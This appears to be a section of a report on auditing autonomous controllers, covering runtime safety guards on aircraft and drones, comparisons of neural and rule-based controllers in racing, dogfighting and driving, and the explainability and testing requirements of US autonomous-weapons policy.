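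Auto GCAS repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began to pull up, and compares that path with a digital map of the terrain. If the path comes too close to the ground, the system starts the manoeuvre. It relies on prediction because no simple formula like v²/16 gives the safe states of a jet above mountains. A braking guard could likewise simulate a full stop at every step. This method handles complicated machines, but small errors in the model matter more the further ahead it has to predict.

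In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn of nearly 9 g. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds before the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) recovered it. *Auto GCAS*, by Lockheed Martin, one of the system's developers, credits it with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* counts 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, but neither source dates its count. The laboratory estimates that the system can prevent 98% of deaths from ground collisions.

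The designers of Auto GCAS ranked their requirements in this order: do no harm, do not interfere, and only then prevent collisions. They knew that pilots would switch off a system that annoyed them, and one pilot thought a single false pull-up would be enough. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers concluded that the system should wait until less than 1.5 seconds remained before it was too late to pull up. By design, pilots can also override the system or turn it off, and it does not activate during landing or refuelling, or when a subsystem it depends on has failed.

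This record shows that a guard can work for years around a controller that nobody can verify. A neural controller might fly close to the limits far more often than a person does, so the record does not show how often a guard would have to step in for one.

### Safety limits on the X-62A

The X-62A is a modified two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force uses to test experimental controllers. Learned agents began flying it in late 2022 and fought mock dogfights against a piloted F-16 in 2023. According to The Air Current, the aircraft has a system of "safety trips", proven in the late 1990s, that monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches a limit, the system disconnects the controller, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to a safety pilot. Engineers upgraded the computers for machine learning but did not change the safety trips. Bill Gray, the test pilot school's chief test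 pilot, called the agents "completely unproven robots" but rated every flight as no riskier than normal F-16 flying.

The guard also made rapid changes possible. Kohler reports in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (2024) that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 flights. The safety pilots never had to switch off the agent during the dogfights, although the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other. Kohler does not say how often the guard tripped automatically, so it is unclear how often the agents came close to a limit. In February 2026, the X-62 still carried test pilots who could disconnect the AI, according to The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026).

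Engineers can put several guards around one network. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network*, analysed the hazards of a proposed flight in which a neural network flies an aircraft into formation with another. A barrier-function guard would prevent collisions and keep the aircraft inside a permitted area, with safety trips as a backup and a pilot as a backup to the trips. The plan also allowed flights only in daylight and clear weather, with no other traffic nearby, so safety would come partly from the choice of conditions.

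In September 2024, engineers flew a guard based on barrier functions on the X-62A. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, report 14 tests over five flights. A human pilot took the place of an AI agent and deliberately tried to break the limits. The guard mixed the pilot's command with that of a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot + λ × backup, with λ = e^(−βh).

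Here h measures how much room the backup manoeuvre would leave, and β sets how late the guard steps in. When h is large, λ is almost zero and the pilot has full control. When h reaches zero, λ is 1 and the backup has full control.

| Limit | Result |
|---|---|
| Altitude of 18,700 to 22,700 feet | Kept, but the aircraft bobbed up and down when the pilot pushed against the limit |
| Boundary of the permitted area | Kept, even when the pilot repeatedly turned towards it |
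| Load of 0.2 to 4 g | Exceeded by fractions of a g |

The aircraft slightly exceeded the load limit because the guard limited only the commanded load, and the real aircraft responded in a more complicated way than the model. A wider margin would have prevented this. The guard also began to act relatively far from the altitude floor, and a stronger response would have reduced the bobbing but left the pilot with less control. In some tests the aircraft lost speed rapidly, which the guard did not prevent because it had no limit on speed loss. Singletary heads 3Laws, a company that turns such methods into products.

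These flights did not test the guard with a neural controller. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) reports an X-62A simulation that tested a guard of this type with a network trained by reinforcement learning. The guard kept the network within its limits after the researchers tuned the guard's settings.

### Guards for drones

F3269 is ASTM International's first standard for runtime guards on unmanned aircraft. It follows the Simplex design, so most of the work of proving safety goes into the monitor, the backup and the switch. A later version allows guards that adjust commands gradually.

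F3269 also covers aircraft with several backups, such as one for avoiding the ground and another for staying out of forbidden airspace. Two backups may command different manoeuvres at once. If the guard deals with the most urgent danger first, the aircraft may avoid a hillside but enter forbidden airspace. A single guard that accounts for both dangers could find a manoeuvre that avoids them, but Hobbs, Mote and colleagues warn that such guards cost much more and take longer to develop.

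A guard can check whole plans as well as single commands. In *Formal Development of Policing Functions for Intelligent Systems*, Bogdiukiewicz, Butler and colleagues (2017) built a checker for a ground station that assigns routes to several drones. An unverified planner proposes the routes, and the checker rejects any that would bring two drones too close together at any time. Until a drone confirms a new route, it may be following either that route or the old one, so the checker requires both to be free of conflicts. The researchers derived the checker step by step from a formal specification, and the planner can change without any new proof. They did not consider communication failures.

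### When a guard fails

A guard can fail when its model is wrong. If the road is slippery and full braking slows the vehicle at 4 m/s² instead of 8, the Simplex guard still takes over at 58 m, and the vehicle hits the obstacle at 20.9 m/s (75 km/h). The designer could assume that every road is slippery, but then at 20 m/s the guard would take over at 52 m instead of 27 m, even on a dry road.

The guard also needs reliable sensors. If the measured gap is 5 m too long, the guard acts 5 m too late and the vehicle hits the obstacle at 7.2 m/s (26 km/h). The designer can subtract the largest expected error from each reading, but this does not help if the camera misses the obstacle. If the guard and the network rely on the same vision system, one error can make both fail. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) therefore recommends using different algorithms or types of sensor, and extends the Simplex idea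 to perception.

Every guard needs a safe fallback, and some machines have no obvious one. A car can usually stop, though stopping on a railway crossing is dangerous. An aeroplane has to keep flying, so its fallback might be to circle in clear airspace. The fallback may also need its own proof. *Formal Verification of Octorotor Flight Envelope Using Barrier Functions and SMT Solving* (Heersink, Sylla and Warren, 2021) proves that a conventional controller keeps an eight-rotor drone close to its commanded tilt and vertical speed, even after some combinations of rotor failures. Other combinations violated the safety conditions, and the proof assumes that the controller has exact information about which rotors have failed.

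If engineers can prove the backup controller safe only in a small region, the guard must step in whenever the machine leaves that region, even when there is no danger. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, reduce this problem by choosing among several backups as conditions change. Their guard kept the system safe when they injected faults and when a network trained by imitation was in control. Frequent overrides can still ruin the task. A racing car that brakes at every slight risk will lose, and its team will be tempted to widen the limits or turn the guard off.

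The hardest limit on a runtime guard is that someone has to specify what it should prevent. A guard can enforce "do not hit the ground" by comparing a predicted path with a map. Most guards for driving deal with similar physical dangers, such as collisions and leaving the road, according to *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026). The paper's framework also checks whether a command would leave the vehicle able to finish its mission, for example by reaching its checkpoints within the remaining budget. Like the checks for physical dangers, this check uses quantities that a computer can calculate.

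A runtime guard cannot reliably enforce the rule "engage only lawful targets", because no known formula determines from sensor readings whether a target is lawful. That may depend on whether a person is a fighter or a civilian, whether they are trying to surrender, and whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive for the military gain. Holding fire is often an easy fallback, but the guard has no reliable test for when to use it. Engineers can enforce simpler rules, such as a permitted area, a time limit or a person's approval for each shot. The area and time checks would still allow a shot at a civilian inside the permitted area.

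### What an auditor gains

With a sound guard, an auditor can verify one important property of the whole machine without understanding the network. The auditor still has to check the guard's code, model and sensors, but these usually change less often than the network. The guard can also produce useful records. The Auto GCAS requirements, for example, call for data on every activation, which would help an investigator work out whether the system acted too late or unnecessarily.

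The auditor learns little about what the network does within the guard's limits. A guarded car might never hit an obstacle but still choose bad routes, brake violently or block an ambulance. The network could even rely on the guard to stop the car every time. In this report's terms, the car is auditable for the property that the guard enforces, and the rest of its behaviour is as opaque as before. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues say that a guard should add to confidence in the main controller, but that engineers still need some evidence that this controller is safe.

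They also advise against a guard when a simple controller can do the job, or when engineers can verify the main controller completely. A guard adds cost, parts that can fail and ways for an attacker to get in. Whether a simple controller is good enough depends on how much worse it performs than the main controller.

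## How the kinds of controller perform, domain by domain

Neural controllers have beaten champion drone pilots in real races and an experienced F-16 pilot in simulated dogfights. The losing side was usually a person, another network or a hand-tuned controller, so these wins do not show how much performance a readable controller would give up. The most direct comparisons between neural and readable controllers come from much simpler simulated tasks.

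### Simulated control tasks

The lunar-lander trees that performed nearly as well as a small network were part of a wider comparison by Hirota and colleagues, who also distilled trees from a larger network, then let some of those trees continue learning by trial and error. The table gives average scores over three training runs.

| Task | Neural teacher | Distilled tree | Distilled tree after further training |
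|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a car in its lane | 191 | 191 | 195 |
| Balancing a pole | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Lunar lander | 292 | 275 | 298 |
| Lunar lander with wind and noise | 270 | 125 | 259 |

With wind, the distilled tree scored less than half as much as its teacher, but further training closed most of the gap. The loss came largely from copying the teacher, so testing only the distilled tree would have overstated how much the tree's form limits performance. Some of the improvement may have come from size, because the trees could add leaves during training and grew from 78 parameters to an average of 171, compared with the teacher's 4,866.

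Both lander tasks have the same eight inputs, so the number of inputs cannot explain why copying failed on only one of them. Across tasks, however, more inputs often go with a larger gap between the copy and its teacher. Ringer and Tokic's distilled trees nearly matched their teachers on the pole and the swimming robot, which have four and eight inputs, but fell far behind on the half-cheetah and the walking robot, which each have 17.

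Those two robots also each have six motors, while the pole task has one and the swimming robot has two. A leaf with fixed outputs stores one command per motor. If each motor has three useful settings, a tree for one motor needs at most three kinds of leaf, but a tree for six motors could need 3⁶ = 729. The number of outputs may therefore matter as much as the number of inputs.

A task can also have many inputs but need only simple decisions. The power-grid tree, for example, learned from a teacher that mostly chose between two actions. An engineer judging whether a readable controller will be good enough should therefore consider how many distinct decisions the task requires, and how precise they must be, before counting sensors.

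### Drone racing

Racing drones fly through gates so fast that a small steering error can cause a crash. In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Nature, 2023), Elia Kaufmann and colleagues raced a drone called Swift against three human champions. Each race was three laps of a 75 m indoor course with seven gates.

Swift won 15 of the 25 races and set the fastest time, half a second ahead of the best human. Of its ten losses, four followed a collision with the other drone, four followed a collision with a gate, and two happened because it was slower. According to *MonoRace* (2026), these races, held in 2022, were the first in which an autonomous drone beat champion-level pilots head to head.

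The controller was a small network with two layers of 128 units. It received 31 numbers, including the drone's estimated position and speed and the location of the next gate. Separate software calculated these numbers from a camera and motion sensors, so the controller never received an image.

The races took place in one hall, on a course Swift had trained for. The researchers had also used motion-tracking equipment to measure how the real drone differed from the simulated one. Human pilots could sometimes carry on after a crash, which Swift had not learned to do.

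Also in 2023, Yunlong Song and colleagues examined why learning works so well in drone racing. In *Reaching the limit in autonomous racing*, published in Science Robotics, they compared a neural controller with optimal control, the standard engineering method. In optimal control, a planner calculates a fast path through the gates and a second component keeps the drone on it. The researchers gave the neural controller no path to follow and rewarded it for progress through the gates. It outperformed optimal control, reaching 108 km/h and accelerations of more than 12 g.

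Suppose the planned path needs full thrust in a bend, but a draining battery supplies only 95% of it, so the drone drifts wide. The tracking component steers back towards the old path because it is designed to follow that path, even if a new line to the next gate would be faster. The neural controller was trained to reach gates quickly with many slightly different simulated drones, so it can take the new line. Song and colleagues concluded that learning performed better because it optimised a better objective, rather than because it was better at optimising.

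If the study's explanation is right, other kinds of controller could share the advantage of neural networks. An evolutionary search could score a fuzzy tree on lap time, and reinforcement learning could train a decision tree on progress through the gates. Either controller might still be too coarse to fly a drone at its limits. The study did not test this, because it compared learning with optimal control.

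In later races, drones had less help than Swift did. In April 2025, the Abu Dhabi Autonomous Racing League (A2RL) and the Drone Champions League held a competition in a hall with no motion tracking. The organisers supplied the drones and chose the course. *SkyDreamer* (2025) reports that the winning drone used one cheap camera and also beat human world champions.

The third-placed team's results show how unevenly these systems can perform. *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025) describes the team's drone, which estimated its position from one camera and motion sensors and took the camera's view into account when planning its path.

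| Event | Time | Average speed | Gates passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter-final | 44.3 s | 8.2 m/s | 22 of 22 |
| Semi-final | 39.0 s | 9.1 m/s | 22 of 22 |
| Final | 36.8 s | 9.5 m/s | 22 of 22 |
| Straight-line race | 5.4 s | 15.4 m/s | 3 of 3 |
| Race against humans | Not finished | Not given | 8 of 22 |

The team cut its time by 17% between the quarter-final and the final. The drone flew much faster in a straight line than on the full course, so motor power probably did not limit its speed there. Completing three timed runs did not guarantee that it would finish against human pilots.

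Neural controllers trained by reinforcement learning are now the state of the art in drone racing, and according to *MonoRace* they are increasingly replacing systems that track a planned path. But the champion-level drones, which *SkyDreamer* classes as chains of separate components, did not steer directly from images. *SkyDreamer* also notes that no earlier drone steering directly from images had combined champion-level flying, onboard computing and a full transfer from simulation to reality.

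An auditor can therefore check the components of such a drone separately, for instance by comparing the estimated position with the true one. The remaining problems involve more than control. *On Your Own* (2025) lists reliable position estimates at extreme speeds and safe races between people and several robots among the open questions.

*Head-to-Head autonomous racing at the limits of handling in the A2RL challenge* (Hoffmann, Sagmeister and colleagues, 2026) describes the software with which a Munich team won the first A2RL race for full-size autonomous cars. Winning depends on the whole system, including its sensors, path planning and engineering, so the result cannot show which kind of controller is best.

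### The AlphaDogfight Trials

In 2019 and 2020, the US defence research agency DARPA held a contest between controllers for simulated F-16s. Eight teams competed in one-against-one fights at close range, using only guns (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022, *AlphaDogfight Trials*).

The simulator replaced bullets with geometry. An aircraft did damage whenever its opponent was within about one degree of the direction of its nose and between 500 and 3,000 feet away. At 2,000 feet, one degree is about 35 feet, roughly the wingspan of an F-16. Damage per second was

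(3,000 − d)/2,500,

where d is the distance in feet, so a shot from 1,000 feet did damage four times as fast as one from 2,500. A fight lasted up to five minutes, and an aircraft that dropped below 1,000 feet lost.

| Match in the final event | Kills |
|---|---|
| Lockheed Martin against PhysicsAI | 13–2 |
| Heron Systems against Aurora Flight Sciences | 17–2 |
| Heron Systems against Lockheed Martin | 16–4 |
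| Heron Systems against a human pilot | 5–0 |

Heron, a small company, trained its controller, Falco, with reinforcement learning. The human pilot, call sign Banger, had graduated from the US Air Force's weapons school and flown F-16s for more than 2,000 hours.

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide et al., 2021) reports that Lockheed's controller also beat a weapons-school graduate 5–0. Five fights are a small sample, since a controller with a 55% chance of winning each fight would win all five in about one of every 20 five-fight matches.

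### What the dogfights left out

The controllers received the exact position, speed, orientation and remaining health of both aircraft. A real fighter has to estimate most of this from radar, cameras and other sensors. The perfect information helped the controllers most with precise aiming, where they were strongest.

Aviation Week's *DARPA*, a report on the final, describes other differences from real flying. Banger sat in a chair with a virtual-reality headset and did not feel the forces of hard turns. Training rules normally forbid pilots to pass within 500 feet of each other or to take certain nearly head-on shots, but the simulator did not enforce these rules, and both aircraft routinely broke them. Banger said Falco could exploit the habits pilots learn under these rules.

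Falco's best tactic was this kind of head-on attack. The Georgia Tech Research Institute, whose learned controller came sixth, says such shots are difficult and fighter pilots do not typically take them (GTRI, 2020). The tactic could be a real discovery or a product of the simulator.

Banger could adapt between fights, but Falco could not learn during the event. In the fifth fight, Banger descended towards the minimum altitude, which was sensible because earlier versions of Heron's controller had flown too low in almost half of their defensive situations. Heron had worked on this fault before the final. Banger survived longer than in the earlier fights but still lost.

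### Did hand-written rules lose?

The entries included learned controllers, expert systems (hand-written rules) and mixtures of the two. DeMay and colleagues do not say which team used which type, so the final ranking cannot show that rules did worse.

Aurora, a Boeing company, has described its rule-based work most clearly. *The intersection between Machine Learning & Guidance, Navigation, and Controls (GNC)* (Hussain, Gaudio and colleagues, 2021) lists five approaches, including an expert system with pilot-designed goals. In another approach, a master controller chose among learned controllers for tasks such as tracking the opponent, and this made the behaviour easier to understand. Aurora also used its rule-based controllers as practice opponents for learned ones.

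Aurora came third in the final ranking that Aviation Today (2020) published. This is a good result for a team that combined rules with learning, but it is weak evidence of how rules perform alone. Aurora concluded that "Performance and trust/interpretability are hard to balance!"

The two leading teams were more sceptical of rules. Brett Darcey, Heron's research head, credited the win to learning everything from basic flying to tactics, and said that some rivals had used expert systems or hybrids (Host, *Heron Systems turns focus to small UAVs after DARPA AlphaDogfight Trials win*). Lockheed's Lee Ritholtz argued in Defense One's *An AI Just Beat a Human F-16 Pilot In a Dogfight — Again* (2020) that rules of thumb limit a controller's performance. Both were explaining their own success, and neither described a test in which only the type of controller changed.

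Lockheed's controller contained a good deal of human knowledge. It had one network for staying behind the opponent, one for taking aggressive shots and one for taking cautious shots. A fourth network selected among them ten times a second. Pilots helped to design the rewards, for example by describing the region behind an aircraft where it cannot shake off an attacker.

Using a fourth network to choose among three others improved performance. In 100 test fights, the full controller beat the cautious network alone 62 times and lost 26 times. Against the aggressive network, it won 65 and lost 16. An observer can see which of the three networks is in control, but not why the fourth chose it. Each of the three has 12,288 units in its hidden layer, too many for a person to follow.

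Pope and colleagues also found that the same network, given the same inputs, produced outputs that differed by about one part in a million when run on a different type of graphics processor. The controller acted 50 times a second, so these differences built up and turned some wins into losses. Lockheed fixed this by cutting the inputs to six decimal places and the commands to two. Without such a fix, an accident investigator who reruns a neural controller may see a different fight from the one that took place.

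### From simulation to real aircraft

The X-62A's mock dogfights in 2023 showed that a learned controller can dogfight in a real jet under supervision, a major step beyond the simulated contest of 2020. GZERO Media's *The military jet that acts alone* reports that DARPA confirmed the flights in April 2024 but did not say which aircraft had won. The flights therefore provide no score to compare with the 5–0 result from 2020.

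A controller that works in one aircraft may not work as well in another. In *BVR Sim*, Sun and Tan (2026) trained a controller only on the F-16 in a long-range air combat simulator. They then used it in four other aircraft without retraining it, though they adapted the lower-level flight controls to each one. It won 45.5% of its fights on average.

The US Air Force is also testing uncrewed fighters designed to fly alongside piloted ones. The first two, General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A, made their first flights in August and October 2025. Collins Aerospace supplies mission software for the YFQ-42A, and Shield AI supplies it for the YFQ-44A. Shield AI bought Heron Systems, the AlphaDogfight winner, in 2021, but that does not establish how much of the YFQ-44A's software is learned, or whether a network would choose its manoeuvres in a fight.

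### Driving

For many years, most driverless cars used neural networks to recognise objects and hand-written code to decide what to do about them. Tesla moved away from this design in early 2024 with version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software. According to the release notes, a single network trained on millions of video clips replaced more than 300,000 lines of code for driving on city streets.

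Engineers call this an end-to-end design because one network turns camera images into driving decisions. Training can then improve every part for the final task, as it did for the racing drones. But the network does not have to produce a reliable list of objects or a separate plan, and without these an auditor has fewer places to look for the cause of a mistake.

Waymo's driverless taxis use a mixed design. They rely heavily on learned models, but the company has also described explicit representations of objects and roads, and a separate layer that checks proposed paths. Mobileye, a supplier of driving systems, has published mathematical rules for safe distances and right of way that can limit what a learned planner does. These checks work like the runtime guards described earlier.

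Motion planning for driving is one of the few tasks on which rule-based and neural controllers have been compared directly. In *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023), Daniel Dauner and colleagues tested planners on nuPlan, a benchmark made from recorded city traffic. Each planner received a map and a list of nearby objects, so it did not have to interpret images.

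Their rule-based planner worked in three steps:

1. It found the centre line of the lane that led towards the destination.
2. It proposed 15 ways of following that line, combining five target speeds with three sideways positions.
3. It simulated each proposal for a few seconds, scored it for safety, progress and comfort, and chose the best.

This rule-based planner beat the learned planners in closed-loop tests, where the planner's decisions control the simulated car. Learned planners did better in open-loop tests, which measure how well a planner predicts the path a human driver took, but that success did not carry over to closed-loop driving. A version that combined the rules with a small network won the 2023 nuPlan competition.

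A short set of readable rules once led the field on nuPlan, which tests planning in realistic traffic without perception. *CarPlanner* (2025) later reported a planner trained by reinforcement learning that outperformed the best rule-based methods on this benchmark. nuPlan leaves out much of real driving, including objects that the car fails to detect.

Safety records from real roads are harder to interpret. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues (2025) compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers over 56.7 million miles, up to January 2025, and found that the Waymo cars had 85% fewer crashes involving a serious injury or death. This is strong evidence that the service was safer than the human benchmark where it operated, although Waymo's own researchers did the study.

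Waymo's 56.7 million miles were too few for a conclusion about deaths alone. The US average is about 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles, or about 0.7 over that distance. Waymo has driven much further since then.

Waymo's crash record also reflects other parts of its operation, such as its laser sensors, detailed maps, remote staff and choice of service area, so it cannot show how much of the safety comes from the controller. Many of Tesla's published figures are for cars with a person ready to take over, and these measure the driver and the software together. Comparing the two companies' crash rates would therefore not show whether an end-to-end network is safer than a mixed design.

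### Images, opponents and unequal effort

The results from racing, combat and driving only partly support what simulated tasks might suggest, which is that readable controllers keep up when the state is a few clean numbers and fall far behind when the input is raw images or the opponent adapts.

There is a strong case for using a neural network to interpret images. The champion-level drones turned images into position estimates before the controller acted, so engineers could in principle keep the vision network and replace only the controller with a tree or a program. An auditor could then read the controller's decision rules, but errors in the vision network would still be hard to predict.

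The gap between rule-based and neural controllers can be large even when the inputs are exact. AlphaDogfight gave every controller about 50 exact numbers, and a neural network still won easily. Unlike the balancing tasks, the fights required very precise aiming and a response to whatever the opponent tried.

To prepare for varied opponents, Falco fought at least four billion simulated dogfights over about five weeks of training, against a league of 102 controllers with different rewards, networks and ways of flying. Heron had it issue commands about ten times a second, while many rivals issued 50, and it learned to fly smoothly enough to hold its aim. None of this requires the final controller to be a network. ALPHA, the fuzzy tree for air combat, also trained against earlier versions of itself.

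Developers have rarely put as much effort into rule-based controllers as into neural ones. The AlphaDogfight organisers built their simplest rule-based opponents by defining a few cases by distance and angle and hand-tuning a fixed command for each. One rule was to fly straight at the target at full speed when it was more than ten miles away and roughly ahead. A more advanced opponent switched between scripted strategies, such as slowing sharply to make a pursuer overshoot. The organisers likened that opponent to a novice pilot and their own learned controller to an expert.

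The fuzzy tree for StarCraft II trained on about 9,000 battles, while Falco trained on more than 400,000 times as many dogfights. The tasks are too different to compare directly, but with so large a gap in training, the controllers built so far are weak evidence about the limits of rules. Rules might improve greatly with more training, or they might stop improving early because a tree small enough to read cannot represent the necessary behaviour.

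*Synthesizing Reactive Character Behaviors for Continuous Games via Programmatic Policy Search* (2026) describes a method by Weng in which an AI coding agent revises a rule-based controller after studying its rewards, logs, tests and replays. Weng reports scores competitive with neural controllers trained by PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. An agent can repeat this cycle many more times than a human programmer would, but each revision may make the rules longer and harder to read.

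Results also depend on the choice of test. *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (2025) argues that standard tasks don't show how well programs handle new situations. But comparisons can also favour programs, for instance when the program receives a ready-made list of objects and the network has to work from the screen image.

A fair comparison in air combat would give a fuzzy tree, a program and a neural network the same sensor data, number of simulated fights and engineering time. It would then test all three, with realistic sensor noise, against opponents that none of them had faced in training. It would also need to limit the size of the tree and the program, since a rule-based controller with 50,000 rules would be no easier to audit than the network.

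## What defence and aviation rules demand

US, British and NATO policies on military AI all call for systems that people can explain or understand, but none of them requires a particular kind of controller, so they leave open the choice between rules and neural networks. Civil aviation relies on a standard that suits handwritten rules much better than trained networks, and regulators and manufacturers are now working on another way to approve networks.

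### The US clause on explainable technology

The main US text is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, which replaced a 2012 version. It counts a weapon as autonomous if, after someone has switched it on, the weapon can choose and attack targets with no more input from an operator. It also covers semi-autonomous systems, in which an operator selects the targets, although software may find, track and prioritise them. It does not apply to cyber weapons, mines or unarmed vehicles, so an unarmed experimental jet with a neural controller falls outside it.

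The directive requires a weapon's technology and data to be "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel", but only as "appropriate" given the potential consequences of an unintended engagement or of interference by outsiders. It therefore may not exclude a network that nobody can follow. A drone that could fire into a crowd presumably needs more transparency than one that jams a radar. The directive does not specify how much transparency each would need, and its glossary does not define "transparent", "auditable" or "explainable".

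The clause also refers to technologies and data sources, not individual decisions. An engineer might satisfy it by explaining how a network learned, how it performed in tests and when it tends to fail, without knowing why it made a particular turn. The wording also allows a stricter reading, in which explaining a technology requires explaining its decisions. The clause does not define "relevant personnel", which may exclude outside investigators.

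The department's five ethical principles for AI, which the directive incorporates, do not settle the question either. The "Traceable" principle requires relevant personnel to have an "appropriate understanding" of the technology, its development and its operation. It mentions auditable methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation. A team could meet much of this with an opaque network if it kept every version of its training data, reward and simulator, and could fall short with a readable fuzzy tree if it had lost its training records. The directive requires officials to turn the principles into "concrete, testable requirements", which could still include a stricter rule about controllers.

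One passage goes a little further and requires officials to verify that the design and interface of any weapon needing senior approval are "readily understandable to trained operators" before the weapon enters service. But an operator can understand a design in outline without being able to predict what the weapon will do. For example, an operator may know that a network proposes manoeuvres and that a guard blocks any that would leave the permitted area, but not which manoeuvre comes next.

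### Testing duties

The directive relies mainly on testing. Weapons must work as expected in realistic conditions against adversaries who adapt, and testers must look for unanticipated behaviour. The aim is "sufficient confidence", which the directive does not quantify. If a weapon completes 300 independent tests without an unintended engagement, testers can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 1%. Showing a rate below 0.1% with the same confidence takes about 3,000 such tests. These figures assume that the tests resemble real combat, where an enemy will search for situations that the testers missed.

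Testing continues after the first operational trials. When engineers change the software, they must check that critical safety features still work and identify any new operating states. A guarded network has a short list of these states, such as "network in control" and "backup in control", but the network itself has no comparable list.

Before a weapon that needs senior approval enters service, tests must also show that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. This favours controllers that engineers can change in one place. In the StarCraft study, the designers corrected a wrong healing priority by changing one rule. Retraining a neural network can change its behaviour almost anywhere, as it did in the car-following repairs.

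The directive does not require mathematical proof, and its glossary specifies that minimising failures does not mean reaching "the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets". A weapon that held its fire while its side lost, as the StarCraft tank did, would not meet the department's definition of success.

### Senior review and its exemptions

Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the under secretary for research in the first and the under secretary for acquisition in the second. The officials check, among other things, that commanders can exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets,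 and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon.

Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security told Breaking Defense in 2023 that the 2012 version required a review but did not explain how to carry it out. The newer version sets out the steps. It also requires a new review if a modified weapon's algorithms have changed so much that the earlier approval no longer covers them. It is unclear how this applies to a retrained network. Retraining may change every number in a network but barely affect its behaviour. Even a change to one threshold in a decision tree, by contrast, may have drastic effects.

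Several kinds of weapon do not need senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, if they select only equipment such as missiles as targets
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles, with the same limit on targets
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-physical force, such as jamming, against equipment

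Without senior review, a neural controller could therefore fly a missile or an armed drone towards a target that an operator has chosen. The weapon would still have to meet the directive's general requirements, including testing and the clause on explainable technology. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for urgent military need, but the waiver does not cover those requirements. LawAI, a legal research institute, lists an "Autonomous Weapons Waiver Policy" among the notable provisions of Congress's defence act for fiscal year 2026.

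Michael Horowitz, who led the Pentagon office responsible for the 2023 update, said at the time that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense. Human Rights Watch (2023) called it an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks.

Officials sometimes describe the directive as stricter than it is. It explicitly provides for weapons that select and engage targets without further input from an operator, yet NOTUS's 2026 article *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a defence official as saying that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* had already pointed out that the 2012 version contained no "human in the loop" requirement, and the 2023 version did not add one.

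### What each kind of controller could offer a reviewer

The directive does not require a particular type of controller, so a manufacturer has to persuade reviewers with evidence. The table compares the evidence that three kinds of controller for an armed drone could provide.

| Reviewer's question | Fuzzy tree | Distilled decision tree | Guarded network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why did it take this action? | The rules that fired and how strongly | The tests that led to one leaf | Recorded inputs and the exact version, for a rerun |
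| What can engineers prove? | Properties of its commands | Properties of its commands, and sometimes of the closed loop | The limits that the guard enforces |
| How can they correct a fault? | Change a rule or a fuzzy set | Change or add a test | Retrain the network or tighten the guard |
| What might a reviewer miss? | Rules that combine badly over several seconds | Faults in rare states | Bad decisions within the limits |

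The fuzzy tree fits the clause on explainable technology most naturally. Its manufacturer could hand over the rules, the specifications and the solver's result for each specification, as the StarCraft controller's designers did. The reviewer would still need to check that intermediate values such as "shot safety" mean what their names suggest.

For a distilled tree, the manufacturer needs evidence about the tree itself, not its neural teacher. The "Traceable" principle is a reason to keep the teacher's training records too, since the teacher's decisions shaped the tree.

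The guarded network has the weakest explanation, but it fits another part of the directive well. A weapon must complete its engagements within a time and area that match the commander's intentions, and otherwise stop or ask the operator for further input. Engineers could build this requirement into a runtime guard and prove that the weapon never fires outside the limits, assuming its clock and position estimates are accurate. The proof would not show that the weapon chooses the right targets within those limits.

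All three controllers may depend on the same vision network to identify targets. If that network mistakes a bus for a military truck, a readable controller only makes it easier to see afterwards that the decision was based on a wrong input.

### The changes of 2026

Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that on 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a policy requiring vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. The order concerns contracts and does not amend the directive, but it would stop vendors from reserving the right to keep a model out of autonomous weapons on the grounds that nobody can adequately audit it. Liang writes that after Anthropic, an AI company, refused to drop its restrictions on fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, the Pentagon took "unprecedented coercive actions" against it.

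On 5 June, President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026) gave the department 90 days to update the directive and required a review every year after that. The update must be consistent with the memorandum's policy, which calls for AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Steerability is the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour towards given objectives, and controllability is the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action.

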